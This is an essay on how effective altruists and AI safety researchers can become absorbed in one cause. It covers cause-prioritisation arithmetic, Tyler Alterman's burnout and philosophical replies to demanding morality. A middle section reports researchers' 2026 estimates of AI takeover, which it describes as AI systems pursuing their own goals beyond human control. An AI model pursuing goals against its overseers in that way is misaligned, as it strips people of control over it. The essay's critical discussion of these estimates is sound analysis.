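# Single-cause absorption and proportion in the effective altruism and AI safety communities

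## How effective altruism compares causes, and why the comparison can end in one

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. It formed in the late 2000s around charity evaluators, a pledge to give away a tenth of one's income and, from 2011, the careers service 80,000 Hours. Many early members came to it through the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that someone who would save a drowning child in front of them should also help a distant stranger. In EA, a cause is a broad problem to work on, such as global poverty, factory farming or the risk of catastrophe from AI.

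AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI from causing great harm. Part of the field is older than EA. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for example, has worked on the problem since the 2000s and holds one of the gloomiest views of it. MIRI wrote in *The Problem* (2024) that its research scientists expect "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade.

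The two communities share funders, staff and audiences. Carlsmith's *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* records a typical case, in which an employee of Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to EA, explains to a student EA group at Harvard why AI might be an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The overlap is partial, since many AI safety researchers at companies and in government have no tie to EA, and many effective altruists work on malaria or farm animals.

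Some people in these communities come to treat one problem, most often AI, as the only thing that deserves their time, money and feeling. They become absorbed, meaning that one cause crowds out their other aims, relationships and interests. Their temperament and the people around them contribute a lot to this, but so does the way effective altruists choose problems.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

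Cause prioritisation means comparing causes by how much good an extra hour or dollar would do in each. Effective altruists usually ask how much good it would do to solve the problem (scale), how few resources already go to it (neglectedness) and how far extra resources would get (tractability). In the version that 80,000 Hours made popular, these are factors to multiply:

good per extra dollar = (good per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

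Suppose the world spends $10 million a year on an obscure disease and $1 billion on a famous one. For either disease, a 1% increase in resources removes 0.1% of the disease, and removing 1% does 1,000 units of good. An extra $1 million raises the obscure disease's budget by 10%, which removes 1% of the disease and does 1,000 units of good. The same $1 million raises the famous disease's budget by 0.1%, which removes 0.01% of the disease and does 10 units of good.

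A hundredfold gap like this explains why effective altruists care so much about the choice of cause. A donor would achieve far less by working twice as hard on the famous disease than by switching to the obscure one. But the gap comes entirely from neglectedness, so it shrinks as donors fund the obscure disease, and it disappears once that disease also receives $1 billion a year.

AI risk does well on scale because the worst outcome would kill everyone. With about eight billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by one in ten thousand saves 800,000 lives in expectation. Longtermists, who hold that the effects of present actions on the far future matter enormously, also count the people who would never be born. In a passage reprinted in the newsletter Future Matters, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that the number of such people is "so huge" that even someone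 who places a relatively low value on those lives will often find work against extinction highly cost-effective. This holds, they write, "as long as we have some understanding of what will reduce that risk."

The case for focusing on AI does not depend on future people. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* says that "standard cost-benefit reasoning" about people now alive might justify that focus. The institute was an Oxford centre for the philosophy and economics of doing good.

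Most of the doubt concerns De Lazari-Radek and Singer's condition, because nobody has measured how far a given research project lowers the chance of extinction. If the true figure is one in a billion rather than one in ten thousand, the expected number of lives saved, out of eight billion, falls from 800,000 to eight. A person can therefore accept everything effective altruists say about the scale of AI risk and still think a malaria charity is a better use of money.

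### From the next hour to a whole life

Suppose someone compares two causes and believes that an hour of work yields 10 units of good in cause A and 9 in cause B. In a year of 2,000 working hours, working only on A yields 20,000 units, working only on B yields 18,000, and an even split yields 19,000. A person who only maximises will spend every hour on A despite its small lead, and would do the same if the figures were 10 and 9.99.

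Uncertainty about the estimates barely changes this result. If each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5, which is optimistically small for AI, the chance that A is really better than B is about 56%. Someone maximising expected good would still give every hour to A, unless spending some time on B would help them learn which cause is better.

The calculation gives a different answer for a whole movement, because a movement has enough people and money to use up the best opportunities. Economists call this diminishing returns. A logarithm is a simple way to model it, and the formula for the two diseases also implies one if each 1% rise in resources always solves the same share of the problem. Suppose the budget is 100 and the total good is 10 ln(a) + 9 ln(b), where a and b are the amounts going to causes A and B. The next unit of money then yields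 10/a in cause A and 9/b in cause B. The movement gains by shifting money toward the higher yield until the two are equal, which happens when a = 1,000/19, about 53, and b = 900/19, about 47.

The movement as a whole should therefore spend almost as much on B as on A, even though A is the better cause at any equal level of funding. If it has already put 90 units into A and 10 into B, its next unit would do about eight times as much good in B as in A. The questions of which cause matters most and where the next person should go can have different answers, because the second depends on where everybody else has gone. 80,000 Hours had to judge both questions in deciding to concentrate on AI, as it announced in 2025 that it would.

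One person's hours are too few to change the movement's totals noticeably, so if the movement has spent too little on cause A, a newcomer does best to work only on A. The economist Steven Landsburg similarly argued in *Slate* in 1997 that a small donor should give everything to one charity, because a gift of ordinary size does not change which charity is best.

Given the estimates, the reasoning up to this point is sound, and it shows where the next hour does the most good. To conclude that "A is the only proper use of my life", a person has to make further assumptions, usually without noticing.

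One assumption is that each additional hour a person works does as much good as the last. This is roughly true of the opportunities in a research field, since one researcher cannot exhaust them, but a researcher's sixtieth hour in a week is seldom as good as the tenth. Over a career, returns may even increase for a while, because the fifth year in a difficult subject is often worth much more than the first. That is a good reason to specialise rather than split a career between two causes, but it applies to working hours and does not justify spending the evening on the same subject.

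Another assumption is that a person needs no rest. A researcher who produces 100 units of work a year for three years, then collapses and produces nothing for two, will have produced 300 units, while a colleague who produces 75 a year throughout will have produced 375. A maximiser who knows this will rest. But the result depends on timelines, meaning estimates of how soon AI will reach some level of ability. If everything that matters happens within three years, the first researcher is ahead by 300 to 225. People who expect transformative AI very soon can therefore justify ignoring the ordinary advice about pacing, but this will be a mistake if the date slips.

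The last assumption is that the person has a single end. Suppose someone corrects for tiredness and takes exactly as many holidays, friendships and meals with their parents as keep their output highest. All of those things still serve only cause A, and the person would have to drop a friend who stopped being restful. Most people value at least some of these things for their own sake. Opportunity cost, the good forgone because time or money went to one thing and not another, then runs in both directions, because an evening spent on research also takes time from a friendship. A figure for good per hour doesn't settle how to trade one against the other. Moral philosophers use the term demandingness for how much a moral view requires a person to give up for others, and some hold that morality requires close to everything. That is a substantive ethical position. It does not follow from 10 being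 more than 9, so it needs its own defence.

### Belief, effort and feeling

People who accuse each other of losing all proportion about AI, or of failing to take it seriously, are often talking about different things. Proportion is a fit between the size of a problem and the belief, effort or feeling a person gives it. Proportion in belief means someone's estimate of the danger matches the evidence. Proportion in effort means the work and money going to the danger match the good they can do there. Proportion in feeling means fear, grief and preoccupation take up a fitting share of a person's inner life. Two people can agree on one of these and disagree on the others.

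AI safety researchers were very pessimistic by the end of 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, backed Coxon that night, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). GDN Online reported that Hubinger called the risk from existing models low in the same post. The worry was about what AI might become once it begins to improve itself.

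*Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes a November post by the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who estimated a "maybe 20%" chance that, within a year, misaligned AI would stop his readers from living normally. This covers far more than extinction, since it includes readers being dead or enslaved, or unable to live normally because of collateral damage such as a major war.

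Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI on human ratings and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in the second week of November, he said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", meaning that AI systems would pursue goals of their own and people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development goes as fast as possible (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 16 November, speaking as a private citizen, he described the danger in the coming year alone as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more if developers take no precautions that slow them down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026),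 by the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%.

These percentages can't be compared directly because they estimate different outcomes over different periods. Hubinger was estimating the risk of extinction over ten years, Shlegeris the risk that normal life would be ruined within one year, and Christiano the risk of a loss of control that many people might survive. A 10% risk in every year of a decade amounts to about a 65% risk over the decade, while a 10% risk over the whole decade is about 1% a year. Each number is also the personal judgement of someone who chose to work on the problem, which people who find the danger remote seldom do. However, researchers inside the companies see models that the public does not. Critics suspect the companies of hyping their products, though that suspicion applies less to Irving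 and Shlegeris than to company staff.

A panel with a wider membership gave much later dates earlier in the year. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys predictions about AI, questioned AI experts and "superforecasters" between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Most superforecasters earned the name by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the valuable tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If AGI does arrive,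 the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2047, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which the institute published in June. Of the experts, 57.5% expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

By contrast, on 10 November members of the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Their main reason, given in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), was a new estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. The panel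 had answered six months earlier, without that estimate. On a smaller question, the panel's median expert expected AI to manage software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. METR credited a model with 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from the definitions, since automating AI research is a narrower feat than outdoing professionals in every office occupation at an affordable price.

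Not everyone who follows the field closely shares the November mood. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks AI is very dangerous, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were treating superintelligence in that year "as a baseline scenario rather than a possibility". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) rejects any plan that needs more time than 2027 allows and any plan that fails if the decisive events come later. The second point matters as much as the first for someone deciding how hard to work and what to give up.

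Even if everyone agreed on the probability, they would still have to settle how much effort the danger deserves, because that depends on how much the effort would lower the risk. Suppose one researcher puts extinction from AI at 50% and another at 5%, but both think that a career in the field would lower the risk by one in a million. Each has the same reason to take the job, worth 8,000 lives in expectation. A third person, who is 99% sure of catastrophe and sure that nothing can prevent it, has no such reason. People in the field have long known that a high estimate is unnecessary. In the discussion of *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, a commenter who questioned whether most safety researchers held more pessimistic views called a 10% risk "plenty high enough" to draw people into the work.

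Feeling is tied even less closely to the size of a danger. Nobody can feel eight billion deaths eight billion times as strongly as one, so fear cannot literally be proportionate. People who talk about a proportionate amount of fear must have some other standard in mind, such as what a person can bear or what helps them act. Even so, outsiders tend to treat feeling as a test of belief. Wennerberg writes that he would be out of his mind if there were a 10–50% chance of extinction next year, and he finds it unsettling that safety researchers discuss the subject in "precise, guarded, clinical terms". He thinks they may have trained themselves to stay calm, but he also suspects that some of them enjoy the drama. He finds activists who chain themselves to OpenAI's gates easier to believe.

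Wennerberg is judging from a handful of public posts, and their tone is weak evidence of what the writers feel in private. Coxon wrote that senior people in the companies choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Still, the expectation of alarm puts pressure on people, because someone who fears that calm will look like disbelief has a motive to show alarm, and perhaps to cultivate it. A safety researcher can hold Hubinger's estimate, work a full week on the problem and sleep well without being inconsistent.

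Burnout and scrupulosity describe what can go wrong with a person's effort and feelings. The World Health Organization treats burnout as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition, caused by chronic workplace stress that a person has not managed successfully. It has three dimensions: exhaustion, growing mental distance from one's job or cynicism about it, and reduced effectiveness at work. Scrupulosity is persistent, distressing worry that one is failing morally. A person can have either without the other, since an exhausted researcher may have a clear conscience, and a scrupulous one may work ordinary hours but lie awake worrying that they should have worked more. The World Health Organization also applies the term burnout only to work, which is hard to separate from the rest of life for someone whose job, friends and moral purpose all belong to the same cause.

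## Tyler Alterman's years of total commitment, 2013 to 2021

For about six years, Tyler Alterman's job, friends and moral purpose all belonged to effective altruism. Before that he lived in New York, where he wrote songs for friends, danced until morning and studied cognitive science because it fascinated him. In 2013, while sitting in a zoo and wondering what animals feel, he began searching the web for what to do with his life. He found Peter Singer, then EA, and moved to the San Francisco Bay Area. There he helped found EA Global, the movement's main conference series, and EA Ventures, a forerunner of its grant-making funds. He also became director of growth at the American branch of the Centre for Effective Altruism. From 2018 to 2021 he spent most of his time lying on mattresses. *Effective altruism in the garden of ends* (Alterman, 2022) describes what led to this and argues that the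 root of his suffering was a philosophical mistake.

AI was only part of what absorbed him. He wanted to help poor children, farm animals and people not yet born, and the duty to do as much good as possible crowded out the rest of his life. But two effective altruists who work on AI safety gave him the model he tried to copy, which they called "Terminator-like focus".

### The price of a film

Around 2008 the blogger Scott Alexander, in *A Modest Proposal*, suggested replacing the dollar with dead children as currency. He had read that saving a child's life through charity cost between $650 and $1,000, and rounded this to $800, so an $800 laptop would cost one dead child. A luxury doghouse in the news, with a spa and a plasma television, came to 500. The proposal was a joke, but Alexander was making a serious point that people easily forget opportunity cost when they see a price in dollars.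 He put his own trip around the world at ten dead children, and wrote that people have a right to spend their money on whatever they want.

Alterman tried to escape the logic and couldn't. He was young and had little money, so he converted the price into hours of his time. He was good at networking and reckoned that he could raise $800 in about two hours, the length of a film. He concluded that if he watched a film instead, a child would die and he would be a murderer.

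Some of the weak points in this inference are numerical. A reader of Alexander's piece noted that by 2021 the estimated cost of saving a child was closer to $5,000. At Alterman's rate of $400 an hour, raising that takes 12.5 hours, or about six films per child. Alterman also assumed that the next two hours would always raise as much as the last two, and that the donors would not have given to something equally good without him. Correcting for all this reduces the number of children left unsaved per film, but not to zero. The word "murderer" also requires the premise that failing to save someone is as bad as killing them, which no estimate of the cost of saving a life can establish.

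Alterman worked 12 to 14 hours every weekday and also worked on weekends. He stopped making art because he thought it was not worth a child's life. He also gave up live music, girlfriends, old friends, phone calls to his mother and his lifelong hope of becoming a father. He sprinted up hills every morning, ordered the wakefulness drug modafinil from India and learned hundreds of techniques for thinking more rationally. Although he had a policy against lying, he sometimes misled people when he thought it might serve the greater good. He cultivated people for their talent, money or connections and valued himself in the same way, repeating variants of "I am an instrument that serves the world." He looked down on effective altruists who still played video games or cooked elaborate dinners. Alterman writes that all of this made him good at his job.

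Alterman even asked Alexander to write a sequel about the opportunity cost of time, to persuade others to become more dedicated. Alexander declined, replying that "nobody can do 100% effective things all the time without going crazy." Alterman, then 24, did not heed the warning.

### Rest in the service of work

After a couple of years he was losing energy. A friend of Elon Musk told him that even Musk made time for fun, and Alterman read that many great historical figures had hobbies and romances. He decided that his aim was right but that he had ignored what people need to keep going.

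So Alterman resumed most of the activities he had given up, but made each one serve a useful purpose. He took walks to enjoy beauty because it might alter his brain chemistry and make him more productive. He went to bars, but only with people he meant to work with. He allowed himself a girlfriend because she was also an effective altruist, and they spent their candlelit evenings planning for the long-term future. When he danced to drums at sunrise beside a lake in Oakland, he wondered how to dance usefully, and tried interpretative dances of important ideas to absorb them better. When he watched films and wrote poems, he felt an urge in the back of his mind for them to refresh him faster. Soon he felt worse than when he had gone without these pleasures, and he could not understand why they no longer restored him.

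Alterman now thinks that an activity restores people only when they do it for its own sake. He compares reading a favourite book for pleasure with reading it to get a top grade. He recalls that his team held dance parties between timed bouts of work while organising the first EA Global. The parties helped them get through applications and emails, and he thinks this was because they turned the office into a rave and "went all in". Dancing by the lake was useful too, but there he kept checking what it was good for.

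Someone who rests in order to work has to keep checking whether the rest is helping, which can spoil an evening off. By Alterman's calculation, two wasted hours meant a death, so he felt the same pressure in his leisure as in his work. Choosing friends for their usefulness also hurt him. When he broke down, he had been out of touch with his old friends for years, and his new ones were all colleagues. He believed that troubling them would disrupt work that saved lives and make him a murderer again.

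Depression could also explain why nothing restored him. One of its main symptoms is loss of pleasure in things a person used to enjoy, so if he was already depressed, films and friends would have stopped helping no matter what he was thinking. It is impossible to tell from Alterman's memories which explanation is right, and both may be true. At least one commenter under the essay recognised the attitude from their own decline from happy person to "eager optimiser" to depression. Other effective altruists had told this commenter that self-care is important because it makes you productive afterwards.

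The next period was a disaster for Alterman, even by the standard he had set himself. He lost the will to live, and it took him hours each day to get out of bed. He had co-founded a start-up, Reserve, to earn money for charity, but he left it, mostly by failing to turn up. He eventually lived on unemployment payments.

Therapy did not help Alterman, partly because he resisted it. He stopped seeing therapists because they treated his altruism as a pathology. In brief spells of energy he tried therapy again, along with antidepressants, exercise, meditation and much else, but he was troubled that they might work. If he got better, his purpose would require him to turn himself back into an instrument, and he had come to think of recovery as his own destruction. He also took part in experimental therapies at Leverage Research, a group of similarly committed people. He found the techniques impressive,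 but they aimed to remove whatever stopped people from working on the world's biggest problems, which was what he feared.

### Was it an illness?

One reader objected that the therapists had been right. The reader argued that effects this severe match the dictionary definition of a pathology, and that it was extreme of Alterman to reject an expert's opinion on something he could so easily have checked. The reader also thought his talk of obligation sounded disturbingly like what people say when they leave cults.

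Alterman was certainly ill. He also says he understood an obligation as something that would make him "Bad" if he failed to fulfil it, and persistent distress about that is close to scrupulosity, though he mentions no such diagnosis. But this doesn't mean his altruism was the illness. A doctor can treat a depressed priest without treating his belief in God, and a therapist who had left Alterman's aims alone might have kept him as a patient. Alterman doubts that therapy and coaching are enough for the most committed effective altruists, because their philosophy gets in the way. His own case supports the narrower claim that treatment is unlikely to work for someone who thinks getting well is dangerous.

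Another commenter asked about a gut illness that the essay leaves out. Replying under the username tyleralterman, he wrote that his burnout and depression began about nine months before the gut symptoms, and that his doctors often see such symptoms follow severe stress. He agreed that the illness then made everything much worse, so it may have prolonged the depression even though it cannot have started it. He was also working 60 to 70 hours a week (not counting weekends), taking a stimulant and seeing few people outside work. Any of these might wear someone down even if moral philosophy played no part.

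Alterman believes that his experience is common among "hardcore" effective altruists, who end up in the movement's most important roles. Several commenters told similar stories, but people who recognise themselves in an essay are the most likely to reply to it. Another commenter, a 42-year-old who had pledged a tenth of his income and never thought he should give more, had found the movement less extreme than Alterman describes. Alterman wrote from memory after he had recovered, and he rushed the ending to meet the deadline of a contest for criticism of EA. A reader can learn from his account in detail how a capable person argued himself into this life and how it felt, but not how often this happens or how much of the depression came from the argument.

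### The drowning child argument

Alterman went much further than Alexander had asked, but arguably no further than Singer. Singer wrote his argument in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had made at least nine million people refugees in East Bengal. The article came out in 1972, and Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer* reprints it with a later postscript. Giving What We Can runs EA's 10% pledge. A course page at Pomona College sets the argument out in four steps, which amount to this:

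1. It is bad when people suffer and die for want of food, shelter or medical care.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
3. By giving aid, we can prevent such suffering and death without a sacrifice of that size.
4. So we ought to give aid.

The example of the drowning child supports the second step. Someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even though it will muddy their clothes. Singer then argues that two differences between the pond and East Bengal don't matter morally. One is distance, which may affect how well we can help but not whether the victim matters. The other is the number of people who could help. Nobody would think it right to leave the child in the water because other bystanders were doing nothing.

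If this is correct, giving to famine relief is a duty rather than generosity, and it is wrong to buy new clothes merely to look well dressed. Taken strictly, the second step requires people to give until giving more would cause them and their dependants as much suffering as it relieved. Singer also offers a more moderate version, which doesn't require us to sacrifice anything "morally significant", but he thinks the strict one is right. He applies the strict version to time as well as money, and concludes that we ought to work full time to relieve great suffering. He allows an exception when overwork would make people less effective. Alterman's first stage follows from the general rule, and his second, when he rested for the sake of his work, follows from the exception.

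Either version of the principle explains why we should save one child even if it muddies our clothes, so the pond example alone does not establish the strict version. It also does not settle what a person owes if they pass a drowning child every hour for the rest of their life, which is closer to the situation of anyone with money to spare. Singer defends the strict version by appealing to impartiality. In the postscript, he rejects the philosopher John Arthur's view that people may give more weight to their own interests simply because those interests are their own.

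Singer also answers those who find the conclusion impossible to live by. He grants that a very strict code might lead ordinary people to ignore morality altogether, but argues that this affects only what we should require of others, not what we ourselves ought to do. By his reasoning, a tenth of one's income could be a sensible amount to ask of the public and still be far less than Alterman owed.

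### Wolf, Williams and a reply

In *Moral Saints*, the philosopher Susan Wolf (1982) accepts that the ideal is moral but argues against it. A moral saint is someone whose every action is as morally good as possible. If the saint is always feeding the hungry or raising money for Oxfam, he is not reading Victorian novels, playing the oboe or improving his backhand. No single one of these is necessary to a good life, but a life with none of them seems "strangely barren". Wolf admits that an Olympic swimmer also gives up a great deal, but she thinks the swimmer just has one desire that is stronger than the others. The saint treats the wish to be as good as possible as having authority over all his other desires, and demotes them.

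Wolf distinguishes a Loving Saint, whose happiness lies in the happiness of others, from a Rational Saint, who wants what other people want but denies himself out of duty. Alterman was a Rational Saint. Wolf suspects such a person of "a pathological fear of damnation, perhaps", or of a self-hatred that prevents him from enjoying life. Alterman described something similar, a dread of being Bad.

Three decades before Alterman danced by the lake, Wolf considered whether a utilitarian, who thinks the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall, could escape by keeping some hobbies. He could keep them, within limits, if they made him more useful, but he would have to monitor them and be ready to drop them whenever they stopped serving the general good. Wolf thinks people can have only "weak and somewhat peculiar" passions under those conditions. She does not claim that a richer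 life would do more good, because the extra happiness would be tiny compared with what the same person could achieve by helping the sick and starving. She concludes that the morally best life need not be the best life to aim at. She offers no rule for balancing morality against other interests, and doubts that anyone could find one.

In *Saints* (1984), Robert Adams objected to her portrait, arguing that real saints are not bland and that an exceptional capacity for joy is more typical of them than gloom. If so, extreme devotion does not have to make a person miserable, and Alterman's misery may have come more from fear and the constant checking than from how much he gave.

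In *Utilitarianism for and against*, Bernard Williams (1973) criticizes negative responsibility, the doctrine that people are as responsible for what they knowingly fail to prevent as for what they do. Alterman relied on this doctrine when he called himself a murderer for watching a film. Williams objects that it makes a person's decisions depend without limit on what everybody else is doing. If someone has built his life around a commitment and the utilitarian calculation goes against it, he has to treat the commitment as one satisfaction among many and give it up. Williams calls this an attack on his integrity because it cuts him off from the convictions his actions come from.

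Williams also points out that if nobody had first-order projects such as raising a family or making music, the utilitarian project of promoting happiness would have nothing to work on. He mocks leisure designed to produce more good works, remarking that if spontaneity is useful, "doubtless we can organize some spontaneity." But Williams also counts causes among a person's commitments. When Alterman tried to give up his purpose, he found that he couldn't, because it was as much a part of him as his love of music. The integrity objection therefore counts against making him give up either his altruism or his art.

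Defenders of a demanding morality can reply that Alterman applied a sound standard foolishly. In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, Railton (1984) imagines a husband, John, who explains that he looks after his wife because people should help where they are well placed to, and he knows her needs best. She could fairly be hurt by that. Railton then turns to people who pursue only their own happiness and so miss the relationships that would make them happiest. A sensible person of this kind would stop calculating and love his wife for her own sake. He could still know that the marriage makes him happy, and consider ending it if over time it made him unhappy. A person can value something as an end without always putting it first. A parent values both spouse and child in this way, and can put at most one of them first when their needs conflict.

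*The Alienation Objection*, from an online textbook on utilitarianism, describes how Railton extends this to morality with the sophisticated consequentialist, someone who is committed to a life that in fact has good consequences but is not especially concerned to think about consequences all the time. Such a person would have told Alterman to enjoy the dance and to consider usefulness only when making large decisions, such as which job to take. This advice addresses the trouble with rest better than anything Alterman tried in his second stage.

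Critics say the problem remains. Cocking and Oakley (1995) argue in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation* that the problem lies in the conditions on which such a person keeps a friend, not only in what he thinks about when they are together. The reply also doesn't reduce how much consequentialism demands. Someone who stops calculating the good he could do during an evening with a friend still has to decide how many evenings to take off, and a strict consequentialist will allow few if each one could have gone towards saving a child.

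Singer and Railton disagree about whether this counts against the theory. Singer thinks an unwelcome conclusion could just as well be a criticism of how we live as of his argument. Railton thinks we would have good reason to doubt a morality that was in hopeless conflict with love, friendship and spontaneity. Alterman's collapse cannot settle the disagreement, because a strict consequentialist also thinks he should have lived differently.

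### From obligation to a wish

Alterman began to recover when he asked where his obligation came from. He did not believe that a god or the laws of physics had imposed it. Society had not imposed it either, since his family and friends would mostly have been happy for him to become a management consultant with more time for them. He then reread a later version of the pond story, *The Drowning Child and the Expanding Circle*, in which Singer (1997) asks students whether they have any obligation to rescue the child, and they unanimously answer that they do.

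Alterman dropped the word "obligation". He imagined that the universe had declared him unalterably good whether or not he helped, and asked himself whether he would still want to save the child. He found that he would, and 96% of the 697 people who answered a similarly worded Twitter poll of his said the same. He concluded that he had been using obligation to force himself to do what he already wanted to do. He valued helping for its own sake, but he also valued music, love and time with friends that way, and none of these took priority over the rest. Neglected values are also central to Logan Strohl's model of burnout, published the following year.

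As Alterman acknowledges, a poll of his followers is weak evidence about people in general. A bigger problem is that the poll didn't ask about the difficult cases, such as the thousandth distant child or the film someone would have to miss to help. Nearly everyone wants to save a child who is drowning in front of them, and Singer's argument begins from that agreement. He claims that the duty to help doesn't weaken with distance and repetition, even though the wish to help usually does.

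Wanting to do something also doesn't show that one has no duty to do it. Most parents want to feed their children and are also obliged to. Alterman looked for someone who would punish him or call him bad and found nobody, but Singer derived the duty from a principle he thinks most people already accept, not from the threat of punishment or blame.

Alterman's argument is stronger if there are no moral truths apart from what people care about. Philosophers call this view moral antirealism, and Alterman writes that most of the effective altruists he knows hold it. If they are right, helping strangers and his music both matter to him because he cares about them, and nothing outside him ranks one above the other. A commenter pointed out that people who care about nobody would then have no obligations at all. Anyone who believes in moral truths can conclude that Alterman has given himself a better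 motive but left Singer's demand unchanged. If antirealism is right, he has removed what made the demand absolute, but he must still decide how much he wants to help.

Acting on what one wants can also be demanding. Alterman admits in the comments that his view "often goes out the window" when he meets extreme suffering. In Berlin he had seen a woman with an open wound walking barefoot through the subway, looking utterly hopeless, and he found his view hard to keep in mind when he thought of millions of others like her.

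One commenter told Alterman that he had been essentially right during his worst years. The commenter argued that Alterman's own joys have value, but no more than anyone else's, so he may indulge them only to stay effective. He might even do best, the commenter added, to deceive himself in the moment and enjoy them as ends in themselves. Alterman replied that the same "value function" had made him care about both strangers and music, so he saw no reason to treat only his care for music as a weakness.

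Another commenter was sympathetic but suspected "a trick". The essay repeats a slogan from Anna Salamon, who had warned at a meeting of the rationality community, a network of people trying to reason better, that those who seek the truth only to reduce existential risk will cut corners. Her alternative was "Rationality for rationality's sake…for x-risk's sake." The commenter argued that anyone who adopts other ends to be more useful still has only one end. To hold the others sincerely, a person must accept that they may do less good. Alterman doesn't quite accept this. One reason he gives for not sacrificing his art every night is that crowding out the rest of life undermines altruistic work in the long run. He may be right, but he justified watching films the same way in his second stage.

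Alterman recommends John Stuart Mill's *Autobiography* to readers in the same state. Mill went through something similar in the 1820s, after he had made all his happiness depend on reforming the world. He asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform happened at once, realized he would not, and felt he had nothing left to live for. He recovered through ordinary pleasures, poetry and music, and went on working for reform. Alterman, unlike Mill, never stopped caring about his cause, but both men kept their causes and say they improved once other things mattered to them as well.

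Alterman proposes "fractal altruism" to make room for several goals. Under it, a community applies the same care and effectiveness to its members, its neighbours and the world. He pictures an ordinary close-knit neighbourhood where friends live near one another, share childcare and support those who work on global problems. Older members could run a daycare while others worked on AI policy, and visitors to a conference on meat substitutes could join the local tango class. He offers no evidence that this works, though friends of his had started similar neighbourhoods in San Francisco and New York. He also concedes that effort spent on the tango class could have gone to the conference. A good neighbourhood would make such choices rarer and less painful, but Singer's argument would still apply to those that remained.

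Alterman compares the community to a tribe in which some members forage while others build shelters. He writes that it would be a mistake to put everyone on the same task unless there is a pressing emergency. Singer thought there was one in 1971, and people who expect transformative AI within a year or two think there is one now. Alterman did not expect AGI within a few years when he wrote the essay. He allows that people who do might still endorse burning out the most dedicated members, although he suspects that looking after one another's other ends would help them cooperate even then. One commenter, who had caught "a bit of panic" about existential risk from friends, thought this exception was a mistake. The commenter wrote that even someone who had to work all night to prevent a disaster the next day would do it better calm than frantic.

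## Leverage Research and accounts of life around MIRI, 2011 to 2021

In 2014 Alterman moved into an apartment building beside Lake Merritt in Oakland. Most of his housemates worked for Leverage Research, a non-profit that the philosopher Geoff Anders founded in 2011, and like him they had organised their lives around improving the world. Alterman had largely argued himself into this way of life. At Leverage, a person's colleagues, housemates, friends and amateur therapists were often the same people, and they all shared the mission.

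Laurenson's *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0* (2026) is the fullest history of the group. Professional fact-checkers reviewed it, and Anders and several former staff spoke on the record. But Laurenson is a close friend of one of her main sources, and she believes she sensed something "demonic" around some former staff. Today in Tabs' *over leveraged* calls her a friend and fan of Anders. Her account of who did what and when is therefore more useful than her suggestions about what the stranger experiences were.

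### Aims, housing and techniques

Anders drew his plan as a chart of about ten boxes. The first reads "Answer all philosophical questions" and the last "Improve the world as much as possible". He told the software billionaire Jaan Tallinn that people fail to solve the world's worst problems mainly because they don't understand human behaviour, and that money, ambition and technology matter less. Tallinn gave $100,000, and the investor Peter Thiel then gave hundreds of thousands.

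Staff could choose their own problem, such as ageing or factory farming. Most ruled out AI early because they concluded that nobody could work on it safely. Nearly everyone also worked on improving themselves, hoping to become capable of the other work. Nevin Freeman, the fifth employee, recalls that they wanted to find out what made a few people, such as Elon Musk, so much more competent than everyone else. In 2017 Anders promised Thiel that within three years Leverage would find or create ten "masters", people who excel at a discipline.

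Their main technique was "charting". A person picked an unwanted behaviour, examined their own thoughts with a colleague's help, and drew boxes for their goals, beliefs and actions, with arrows showing how one led to another. The pair then looked for the belief that kept the behaviour going and discussed it until it changed. Freeman charted his discomfort when walking past strangers. He and a colleague traced it to his beliefs about how society labels some people creepy, and talked these through until he felt a wave of relaxation. Afterwards he was less anxious in public.

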